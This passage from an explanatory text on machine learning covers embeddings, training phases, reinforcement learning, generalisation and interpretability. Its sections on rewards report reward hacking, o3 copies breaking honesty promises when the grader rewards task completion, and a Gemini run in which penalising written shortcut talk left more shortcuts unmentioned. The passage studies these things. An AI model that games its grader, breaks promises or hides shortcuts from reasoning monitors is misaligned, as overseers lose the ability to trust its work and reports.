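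By the same argument, historical years should form an open curve, because 2020 does not lead back to 1700. Karkada and colleagues found that curve in the Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that the entries for those years depend on more than the interval between years. "May" also sits off the circle of months, because it is a verb as well as a month, and the researchers left it out when choosing the axes.

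They then compared the predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They entered "The month of the year is" followed by each month and recorded the numbers inside the network at the last token. The months again formed a circle, this time with "May" in its place, because the sentence makes clear that the word means the month. The years formed a curve too, but years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar representations because the model processes digits separately. The proof applies only to word embeddings, so for language models the theory fits the results well but has not been derived. It also leaves open whether a model uses the circle to calculate with months and whether such a structure counts as a model of the world, which later sections discuss.

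In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence by setting all 144 entries between months in the table to 0, as if the months occurred independently of one another. The paper's summary instead describes the test as deleting all sentences in which two months occur together. Embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word still put the months in a circle in the right order, and the products of the months' embeddings came close to the erased entries. The information was still present in how the months occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

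Compression matters here because an embedding large enough to store the whole table could have reproduced the zeros as well. A smaller one keeps the patterns that many words share, and 144 odd entries out of 625 million hardly affect those patterns. Such a model can therefore make a sensible prediction for a pair of words that never appeared together in its data.

The theory applies to categories as well as seasons. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in a tree of categories occur together more often. The strongest patterns then separate plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found the same order in word2vec-style embeddings and in the weights that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

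### How language models go through n-gram phases

A full language model can in principle use the whole preceding text, but early in training its predictions resemble those of a count table. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracked this in 1,418 copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on two collections of text. They included transformers, the networks with attention layers that most chatbots use, and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. Each copy assigned probabilities to tens of thousands of words in ordinary English sentences that were not in the training data. The researchers compared these with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, counted in the model's own training text.

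In every type of model, the predictions first came to resemble unigram probabilities, which are how common each word is. Their correlation with bigram (two-word) probabilities peaked later, then their correlation with 3-grams, and so on. As the predictions came to match longer sequences, they matched the shorter ones less, and this drop was larger in larger models. From the 80th training step on, the predictions of the three designs in a matched comparison correlated at 0.93 or more, so the order of the phases seems to depend more on the task and the text than on the network.

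Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's output from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity between its embedding and those of the words before it. When word frequency had its greatest influence, these three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later fell, but after the earliest training steps it was never below half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

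These are correlations between predictions, and any good predictor of English will agree with n-gram counts to some extent, however it works inside. The dates of the phases are also uncertain, because a model can encode something before its output shows it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave "The keys to the cabinet" to a billion-parameter model after 1,000 training steps, and it preferred "is" to "are". The last layer of weights turns the model's internal state into scores for words. When the researchers kept the internal state but replaced that layer with the one from the end of training, the model preferred "are". The internal state had therefore already encoded that the subject was plural.

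### Where counts stop explaining the model

After the earliest training steps, the share of the variance that Michaelov and colleagues could not explain grew most in the biggest models. Late in training, these models also began to beat smaller ones on standard tests. Some of the unexplained variance may come from sequences longer than five words. But some predictions can't come from any table of the training text, however long. If a story introduces Tamsin Quoll, a reader who later sees "Tamsin" expects "Quoll", even if the two words had never appeared together before that story. Language models also learn to do this. They find the earlier occurrence in the same text and predict that the same word will follow, a process called *induction*.

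In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella measured when this kind of processing begins. They tested three models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. Each time, they replaced the output of the attention steps for only the 1,000 most common tokens, which account for about 65% of text, with an average calculated from a large collection of text. The average depends on which tokens are present but not on their order.

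Up to about step 100, the replacement made no difference to the loss, which had already fallen by more than 3. A fall of 3 means that the probability of the correct token had risen about twentyfold on average. From around step 128, the original models had a lower loss, and the gap grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction develops. This happened after the same amount of text in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

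Adler and colleagues also tested how well co-occurrence counts predict each token's average representation inside a fully trained network. In GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, these predictions had a similarity of 0.83 to the real averages, compared with 0.91 for predictions from the model's own average attention. The counts therefore account for much of the average representations, but less of what a model does with a particular text. By the end of training, the three models with averaged attention had similar losses, and the larger models' advantage came almost entirely from processing that depends on the context.

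## How does reward shape what a model does?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a score for its actions, called the *reward*, instead of from a target. The model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the model observes. A program or a person provides the reward, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward.

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) gives a very small example, a simulated creature with two neurons for eyes and two that move its flippers. Three numbers determine its behaviour: the strength of the connections on the same side of the body, the strength of the crossed connections, and its speed in the dark. The reward is the amount of light it meets. Before each try, the algorithm changes the three numbers slightly at random. If the try goes better than earlier ones, the algorithm shifts the numbers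 in the direction of that change. If it goes worse, the algorithm shifts them in the opposite direction.

After 250 tries, the creature swam fast but veered away from the light at the last moment. After 500 it charged at the light and couldn't stop, and after 2,000 it followed the light closely. Hundreds of creatures with different starting numbers ended up behaving the same way. When Bhatia and Banerjee rewarded avoiding the light instead, the same algorithm produced creatures that fled or stayed still.

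### A policy gradient for two actions

Changing parameters at random and watching the score works for three parameters but is slow for millions. Policy-gradient methods instead try out different actions, then use backpropagation to find how each parameter affects the probability of the action the model took.

Suppose a policy chooses between action A, which pays 1, and action B, which pays 0. It has one parameter, θ, and

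P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is J = P(A) × R(A) + P(B) × R(B), where R is the reward for each action. To raise J, the algorithm needs its derivative with respect to θ, but after each choice it sees the reward for only one action. The solution is to rewrite the derivative. Since the derivative of ln P is the derivative of P divided by P,

dJ/dθ = P(A) × [R(A) × d ln P(A)/dθ] + P(B) × [R(B) × d ln P(B)/dθ]

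This is the average of the brackets, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The algorithm can therefore let the policy act, calculate the bracket for that one action, and be right on average:

change in θ = learning rate × reward × d ln P(action taken)/dθ

For this policy, the last factor is 1 − P(A) after A and −P(A) after B. With a learning rate of 1 and θ starting at 0, choosing A twice gives

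| Choice | Reward | Change in θ | New θ | New P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 1 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A | 1 | 1 × 0.38 = 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

If the policy chooses B, the reward is 0 and θ stays the same, so the algorithm doesn't learn that A would have earned a higher reward. Algorithms usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.5, choosing A at the start changes θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and choosing B changes it by −0.5 × −0.5, which is also 0.25. The average change is the same as without the baseline, but the algorithm learns from both choices.

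The policy also has to try an action before reward can strengthen it, so reinforcement learning needs *exploration*. If θ started at −5, the policy would choose A only about once in 150 tries, and without a baseline it would learn nothing until then. A policy that settles early on a mediocre action may never find a better one.

Most policies act in many situations and give the actions different probabilities in each. They store a correlation between an action in a context and the reward that comes later. Unlike the correlations in Graham's sorted emails, this one comes from data the policy itself produced, so the data change as the policy learns.

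### When the reward comes at the end

A model learning chess may receive a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, dozens of moves after the decision that mattered. The simplest method treats that result as the reward for every move. If the model blunders but still wins, training makes the blunder more likely, along with the good moves. It takes many games to reveal that the blunder is associated with losing.

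A *value estimate*, which predicts the later reward from a given position, speeds up learning. Suppose the model estimates its chance of winning at 0.60 before a move and at 0.45 after the opponent replies. The algorithm can lower the earlier estimate before the game ends and use the difference, −0.15, as a score for the move. Samuel's checkers program already compared earlier and later scores in this way.

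Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and the program played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position with the best estimate. Its first games were close to random. Later versions, which also used board features Tesauro had designed, played nearly as well as the best humans. The dice provided much of the exploration by forcing the program into positions it would not have chosen. For some opening rolls, TD-Gammon chose a less risky move than the one experts had long recommended, and tournament players adopted it.

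DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess from the rules and games against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move and a value estimate for the position, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves ranked highest in the search, and its value estimate towards the result of the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be calculated from the numbers inside the trained network, although it was not trained on any human games. These concepts presumably appear because they help predict who will win.

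### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For these positions, they searched for directions in the network's internal numbers that were associated with AlphaZero's planned sequence of moves, and treated each direction as a possible concept.

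They then filtered the concepts. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and tested that version on other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce each concept, which removed 27.1% of those left.

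Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The detour left a weakness in the opponent's pawns. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever".

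The study was small, and each of the four players attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lessons. Still, the study makes it plausible that reward alone led AlphaZero to ideas that very strong players didn't know but could learn.

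### Language models and checkable answers

For a language model, each token is an action. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To grade code, the program can run tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training starts from a pretrained model because a network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so training would have nothing to strengthen.

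A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a score of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The standard version also divides these scores by the spread of the rewards. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

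Every token in an answer gets the same score. If a solution reaches the correct final answer despite a pointless detour or two mistakes that cancel out, training makes those more likely too. As with the blunder in the won game, the algorithm needs many other answers to distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained language models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. One reward was random, in effect a coin toss for each solution. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29 points, and rewarding wrong answers also helped. But these spurious rewards often did nothing for models from other families, such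 as Meta's Llama.

A reward decided by a coin toss can't show which solutions are good. In the two-action example, if A and B were both rewarded at random, the updates would cancel out on average, though chance could still shift a particular policy towards one action. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and that these solutions were correct more often than its others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to more than 90%.

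The habit could grow because the updates do not cancel out exactly under GRPO, which limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability, typically to about 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.1 can therefore be pushed up only to 0.12. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so only downward pushes can hit a limit. On balance, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* likewise concludes that random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are, and warns that the model can also concentrate on bad choices.

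*Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* objects that Qwen had probably seen the test questions in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, the model completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its results consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* traces the gains to particular layers, where training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen for other reasons.

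Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports gains from random rewards with data sets that aren't listed among Qwen2.5-Math's published training sources, though the model may still have seen copies from elsewhere on the web. Either way, the random rewards brought out something the model had already learned. A higher test score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless researchers also try random rewards and fresh questions.

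### Running past the coin

Even a correct reward can reinforce the wrong behavior. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes policies trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the policies generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still dodged the enemies, so they had kept their skill at the game.

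During training, every run that reached the coin also reached the end, so the reward was the same whether the policy responded to the coin or to the wall behind it. More varied levels break this correlation. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and that was enough for the policy to collect coins anywhere.

### Learning what the grader wants

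In every task, a language model's reward goes along with a high score from the grader, the program that checks its answers. A model whose training texts describe how such graders work could learn to predict what the grader checks for and produce it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward hacking*, which is getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. A well-known policy for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that completes a coding test honestly only because it expects the grader to detect cheating is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

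Researchers can't tell the difference from behaviour alone while the grader rewards what the designers want. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version of these documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version swaps the two preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

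| Copy of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The documents had to give two authorities opposing preferences because models inferred one authority's preference from another's. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law prefers a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. Højmark and colleagues also used opposing preferences to test harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little.

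These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Both versions of the documents also had a side effect at the early stage. They made the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they mention honesty so often. The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that RLVR always makes models reward-seeking.

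Varied training, which solved the problem in CoinRun, might make this one worse. A trick that works in one coding task is strengthened only there, whereas working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every task. *Physics of RL* models this idea with simple mathematics. In this model, if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, adding more kinds of task eventually makes reward-seeking dominate. The model rests on admittedly unrealistic assumptions, such as that practice at solving a task directly doesn't improve attempts that involve thinking about the grader.

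*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, given the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

Developers can look for such strategies in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but reward shapes this text as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

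## Why do patterns in the training data hold for new cases?

The curve 2 − 0.5x + 0.5x² passes through the three points used earlier, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and at x = 4 it predicts 8. But (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is zero at all three points, so adding any multiple of it gives another curve that fits just as well. Adding it changes the prediction at x = 4 to 14, and subtracting it changes the prediction to 2. In the same way, infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different predictions for new cases. To predict anything, a learning algorithm therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the data and that favor some of these rules over others.

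### No free lunch

Suppose an algorithm has seen three of the four cases of exclusive-or: (0, 0) gives 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. Exclusive-or and ordinary "or" both fit these examples, but exclusive-or gives 0 for (1, 1) and "or" gives 1. If both rules are equally likely, either prediction has an even chance of being right. The *no-free-lunch theorem* extends this to problems of any size. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the unseen cases, every learning algorithm does exactly as well as random guessing.

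The theorem depends on counting all those possibilities equally, and in nearly all of them the labels follow no pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. If some worlds are more likely than others, an algorithm can do better than guessing. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that its performance depends on how well it matches the targets that actually occur. Some algorithms are also better than others, though none is best. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022), for every learning algorithm there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in further situations too.

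### A guarantee from counting rules

Most theory assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Testing tabular models on an unfamiliar hospital breaks this assumption. When the assumption holds, training error works like an opinion poll, and a guarantee follows in three steps.

1. Fix one rule before looking at the data. The chance that its error on n training examples is lower than its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
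2. A learning algorithm chooses among H rules after seeing the data, so it may pick one that merely got lucky. The chance that at least one of the H rules looks too good by more than ε is at most H × e^(−2nε²).
3. Set this chance equal to a small number d and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − d, this gives

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules that take 1,000 bits to write down, so ln H is 693. For d = 0.05, the square root is about 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.06 with 100,000.

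This guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple, but a short rule with a low training error may not exist. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels. Every rule is then wrong half the time on new cases, and with 10,000 training examples there is a 95% chance that every 1,000-bit rule gets at least 31% of the training labels wrong. If a 1,000-bit rule gets only 5% wrong, it almost certainly reflects a real pattern. In most of the worlds that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over, no such rule exists.

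The formula explains the traditional advice to consider neither too few rules nor too many. With too few, none may fit well, which is called underfitting. With too many, the algorithm can find one that fits the noise, which is called overfitting. For infinite sets of rules, theorists replace the count with capacity, a measure of how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. The number of parameters is a poor guide to capacity. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but unlimited capacity, because a large enough α makes the curve wiggle fast enough to fit the labels.

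### Networks that memorise random labels

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down. With 50,000 training examples, the formula allows its error on new cases to exceed its training error by about 1,490 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100 percent. One way to keep the theory was to suppose that training can reach only a small fraction of the rules the network can represent.

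Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ruled this out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced the training labels with random ones. With the same training settings, their networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new images they could only guess, which gives an error of 90% with ten classes. With the real labels, the same networks also fitted the training data, but they did well on new images. As the researchers randomised a larger share of the labels, the error on new images rose towards 90%.

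The researchers also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions, and the networks trained on real labels still generalised well, though not quite as well as before. The network, the algorithm and the set of rules it could learn were the same in both cases. Only the labels differed, so an explanation of why networks generalise has to involve the rule that training finds for particular data.

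### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that error on new cases can fall twice as a model gets bigger. The error first falls and then rises as the model begins to fit noise, as in the traditional account. It peaks around the point where the model is just big enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

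Suppose a model has one training example, with a target of 1 and a single predictor whose value is 0.1. An exact fit requires a weight of 10, so if noise shifts the predictor by 0.1 in a new case, the prediction is off by 1. Now suppose the model has ten predictors, each with the value 0.1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, but gradient descent starting from zero raises all ten weights equally and stops when each is 1. If noise shifts every predictor by 0.1 in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and the prediction is typically off by about 0.32. The bigger model is less sensitive to noise because many sets of weights fit the example and gradient descent found one with small weights.

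*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation in general terms, and warns that double descent doesn't mean bigger models always generalise better. Theorists can calculate the whole curve for linear regression and a few related models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory for ordinary deep networks.

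### The argument from simplicity and compression

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that theorists have had the tools to explain these results for decades. He traces double descent to at least 1989 and reproduces both phenomena with models much simpler than deep networks. He thinks a learning algorithm should be able to represent almost any rule but prefer simple ones, a combination he calls a *soft inductive bias*.

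His main example is a polynomial with many powers of x, trained on

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers cost more. If the points lie on a straight line, the model chooses the line, although it could have chosen countless wigglier curves. If the points are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits them anyway. Wilson tried a penalised polynomial of order 15 on three problems with training sets of different sizes. It did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised one of order 15 every time. (The penalty counts for less as the data grow, so more complicated rules can win.)

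A small change lets the guarantee take such preferences into account. The original version split the permitted failure probability d equally among all H rules. The new version gives each rule h its own share, P(h). The shares must be fixed before anyone sees the data and add up to at most 1. The term ln H then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If the share halves with each extra bit in a rule's description, this term is about 0.69 times the number of bits. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, regardless of how many other rules it could have represented.

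This distinguishes real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all must contain that information, so it generally can't be compressed below that size. At that size, the formula allows a gap of 107 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Networks trained on real labels can be much more compressible. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of parameters so far that the formula guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

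Wilson argues that training finds compressible networks because they take up most of the space of weight settings that fit the data. In a big network, many of these settings can change a little without raising the loss, so they can be stored with less precision. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random and kept the networks that happened to have a low loss. These generalised about as well as trained networks. The preference for compressible networks therefore seems to come largely from the structure of the network, though gradient descent may add to it. Wilson acknowledges that it is still unclear why the preference gets stronger as networks grow.

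Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimated the information in a network from its training alone. They trained it on one block of examples, measured its log loss on the next block, added that block to the training data, and repeated this until they had used all the data. They then added up these losses and subtracted the final model's log loss on the same labels. The difference measures how much the model had to learn, and its correlation with the gap between training and test error was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. This close match is less surprising than it looks, because the model predicts the labels in each new block before training on them, so the measure already includes a test of generalisation.

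### Why should simpler rules be truer?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this kind of explanation has a gap. The original guarantee depends on how many rules there are, not on how simple each one is, so short rules help only because there are few of them. A list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ very complicated rules would have the same guarantee, provided that someone fixed the list before seeing the data.

The length of a rule also depends on the language used to describe it. Anyone can design a code in which a favourite rule takes one bit and a straight line takes a million. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every predictor can be seen as preferring simple rules under some system of description. The claim that networks prefer simple rules is therefore informative only if that system is specified, and even then it doesn't explain why those rules should predict well.

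Wilson can reply that the compression guarantee applies to individual networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the guarantee is useful only if the rules that fit the data are also short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine the 16.6% figure, because the guarantee holds for any data distribution as long as the code was fixed in advance and new images come from the same distribution as the training images. The guarantee can't explain why a compressible network fitted the photographs when none would have fitted the random labels. The explanation must lie partly in the photographs. Wilson more or less accepts this, since he argues that real data tend to have short descriptions.

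Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap. The first is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The third is to look for the particular structure that makes a particular kind of data learnable. For photographs, they cite work by Batterman and Woodward, who point to statistical regularities that real images share and that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This third approach is the most modest but the easiest to test, because researchers can measure the structure directly. It succeeded, for example, in using word counts to explain the circle of months.

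### Where the preference for simplicity hurts

If success depends on a match between the algorithm and the data, the same preference should help on some tasks and hurt on others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the nonlinear step inside small networks. The usual step, max(0, z), favours smooth, slowly changing functions. For each task, the researchers used an outer training loop to find a replacement whose shape gave the best results on held-out examples.

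The replacements hardly helped with classifying images. When the search started from max(0, z), it ended very close to a smooth version that practitioners already use. But when the networks had to predict the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the replacements clearly improved accuracy, and the better networks computed more complicated functions.

On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than boosted trees, but networks with the new steps matched them. In a table, a small change in a predictor, such as the day of the week, can make the target jump. A tree can represent the jump with a single question, whereas a network biased toward smooth functions fits it poorly. The new steps made the largest difference in arithmetic with remainders, where the answer repeatedly rises and then drops back to zero. When the task was to add numbers and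 find the remainder after division by 27, networks with the new step learned about ten times faster. A single step designed for 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for max(0, z).

These were small, plain networks, and the best modern networks for tables have other ways to represent jumps. But the results make it hard to treat a preference for simplicity as a general reason for success. That preference can also lead a network to rely on a simple shortcut when the intended predictor is more complicated.

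### Equal test scores, different models

Even a well-matched algorithm can fit the same data in different ways. Breiman's 32 neural networks had about equal test error but gave different pictures of the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name. A task is *underspecified* if training can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. The guarantee above doesn't help us choose between these models, because it covers only new cases from the training distribution.

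In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, for example, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained a speech recognition model, Granite-Speech-2B, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. They did this six times, starting from the same weights and changing only the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Here the seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which units the training procedure temporarily switched off.

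On audiobook recordings kept out of training, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. Choosing the model with the best score on the audiobook test would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice. A larger version of the model, trained with three random seeds, showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

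The seeds also affected how well the models worked for different groups. In another collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between the six models. The usual margin of error, which Ginjala and colleagues calculated by resampling the test recordings for a single model, was 1.76 points wide. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech generally reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups, but didn't remove it. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one didn't reduce it.

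Comparing one trained model from each method can therefore mislead even if the test set is large. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point for medical imaging, where a new method may seem better only because of its seed. Training each method several times with different seeds shows how much the seed matters, but researchers have to test a model in a new setting to find out how it behaves there.

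### What theory can explain so far

Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about explaining generalisation in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), but much of what they count as understood concerns simplified networks. If a network has no nonlinear steps, theorists can often calculate the whole course of its training. It learns the strongest patterns first, much as word2vec does. If a network is extremely wide and its weights barely move during training, theorists can accurately predict its error on new cases from the structure of the data. But the hidden units of such a network hardly change, so the theory doesn't cover the learned predictors that make ordinary networks useful.

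Researchers have found regularities in realistic networks that they can't yet derive from theory. For example, the loss on new cases falls along a smooth curve as models and data sets grow, but no theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be. Simon and colleagues also list as an open question whether deep networks minimise any precise measure of complexity and, if so, which one. It could be the length of the shortest program, the size of the weights, or something nobody has defined yet.

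They conclude from the no-free-lunch theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues do from the compression argument, that deep learning must depend on structure that its successful applications share. Some of that structure is known. Images and sounds have patterns at many scales, and in most languages a few words are very common while most are rare. But nobody has a theory of natural data that predicts which rule a network will learn from it.

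## What procedures have been found inside trained models?

Researchers can also look for the learned rule inside the trained network. They can read every weight and every intermediate number, but few of these mean anything on their own. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the steps a network takes from input to output. Many of its most detailed results concern arithmetic, where researchers know what a correct procedure looks like and can generate as many test questions as they need.

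### Finding features and testing them

Each layer of a language model adds something to the list of numbers for each token. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that occur with something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 9. They call such a pattern a *feature*, although the word can also mean a predictor in the input. Single units, called neurons, often make poor features because one may respond to several unrelated things. A common solution is to train a second network that reproduces the numbers inside the first one using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers or a program then label each new unit based on the texts that activate it.

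The next step is to trace which features raise or lower which others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The trace showed that features for Dallas raised features for Texas, which in turn raised features that promote the word "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

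A trace is only a hypothesis, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Researchers also commonly use *ablation*, which means switching a part off or fixing it at its average value, and *patching*, which means copying some of the model's internal numbers from a run on one input into a run on another.

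### Adding numbers on a circle

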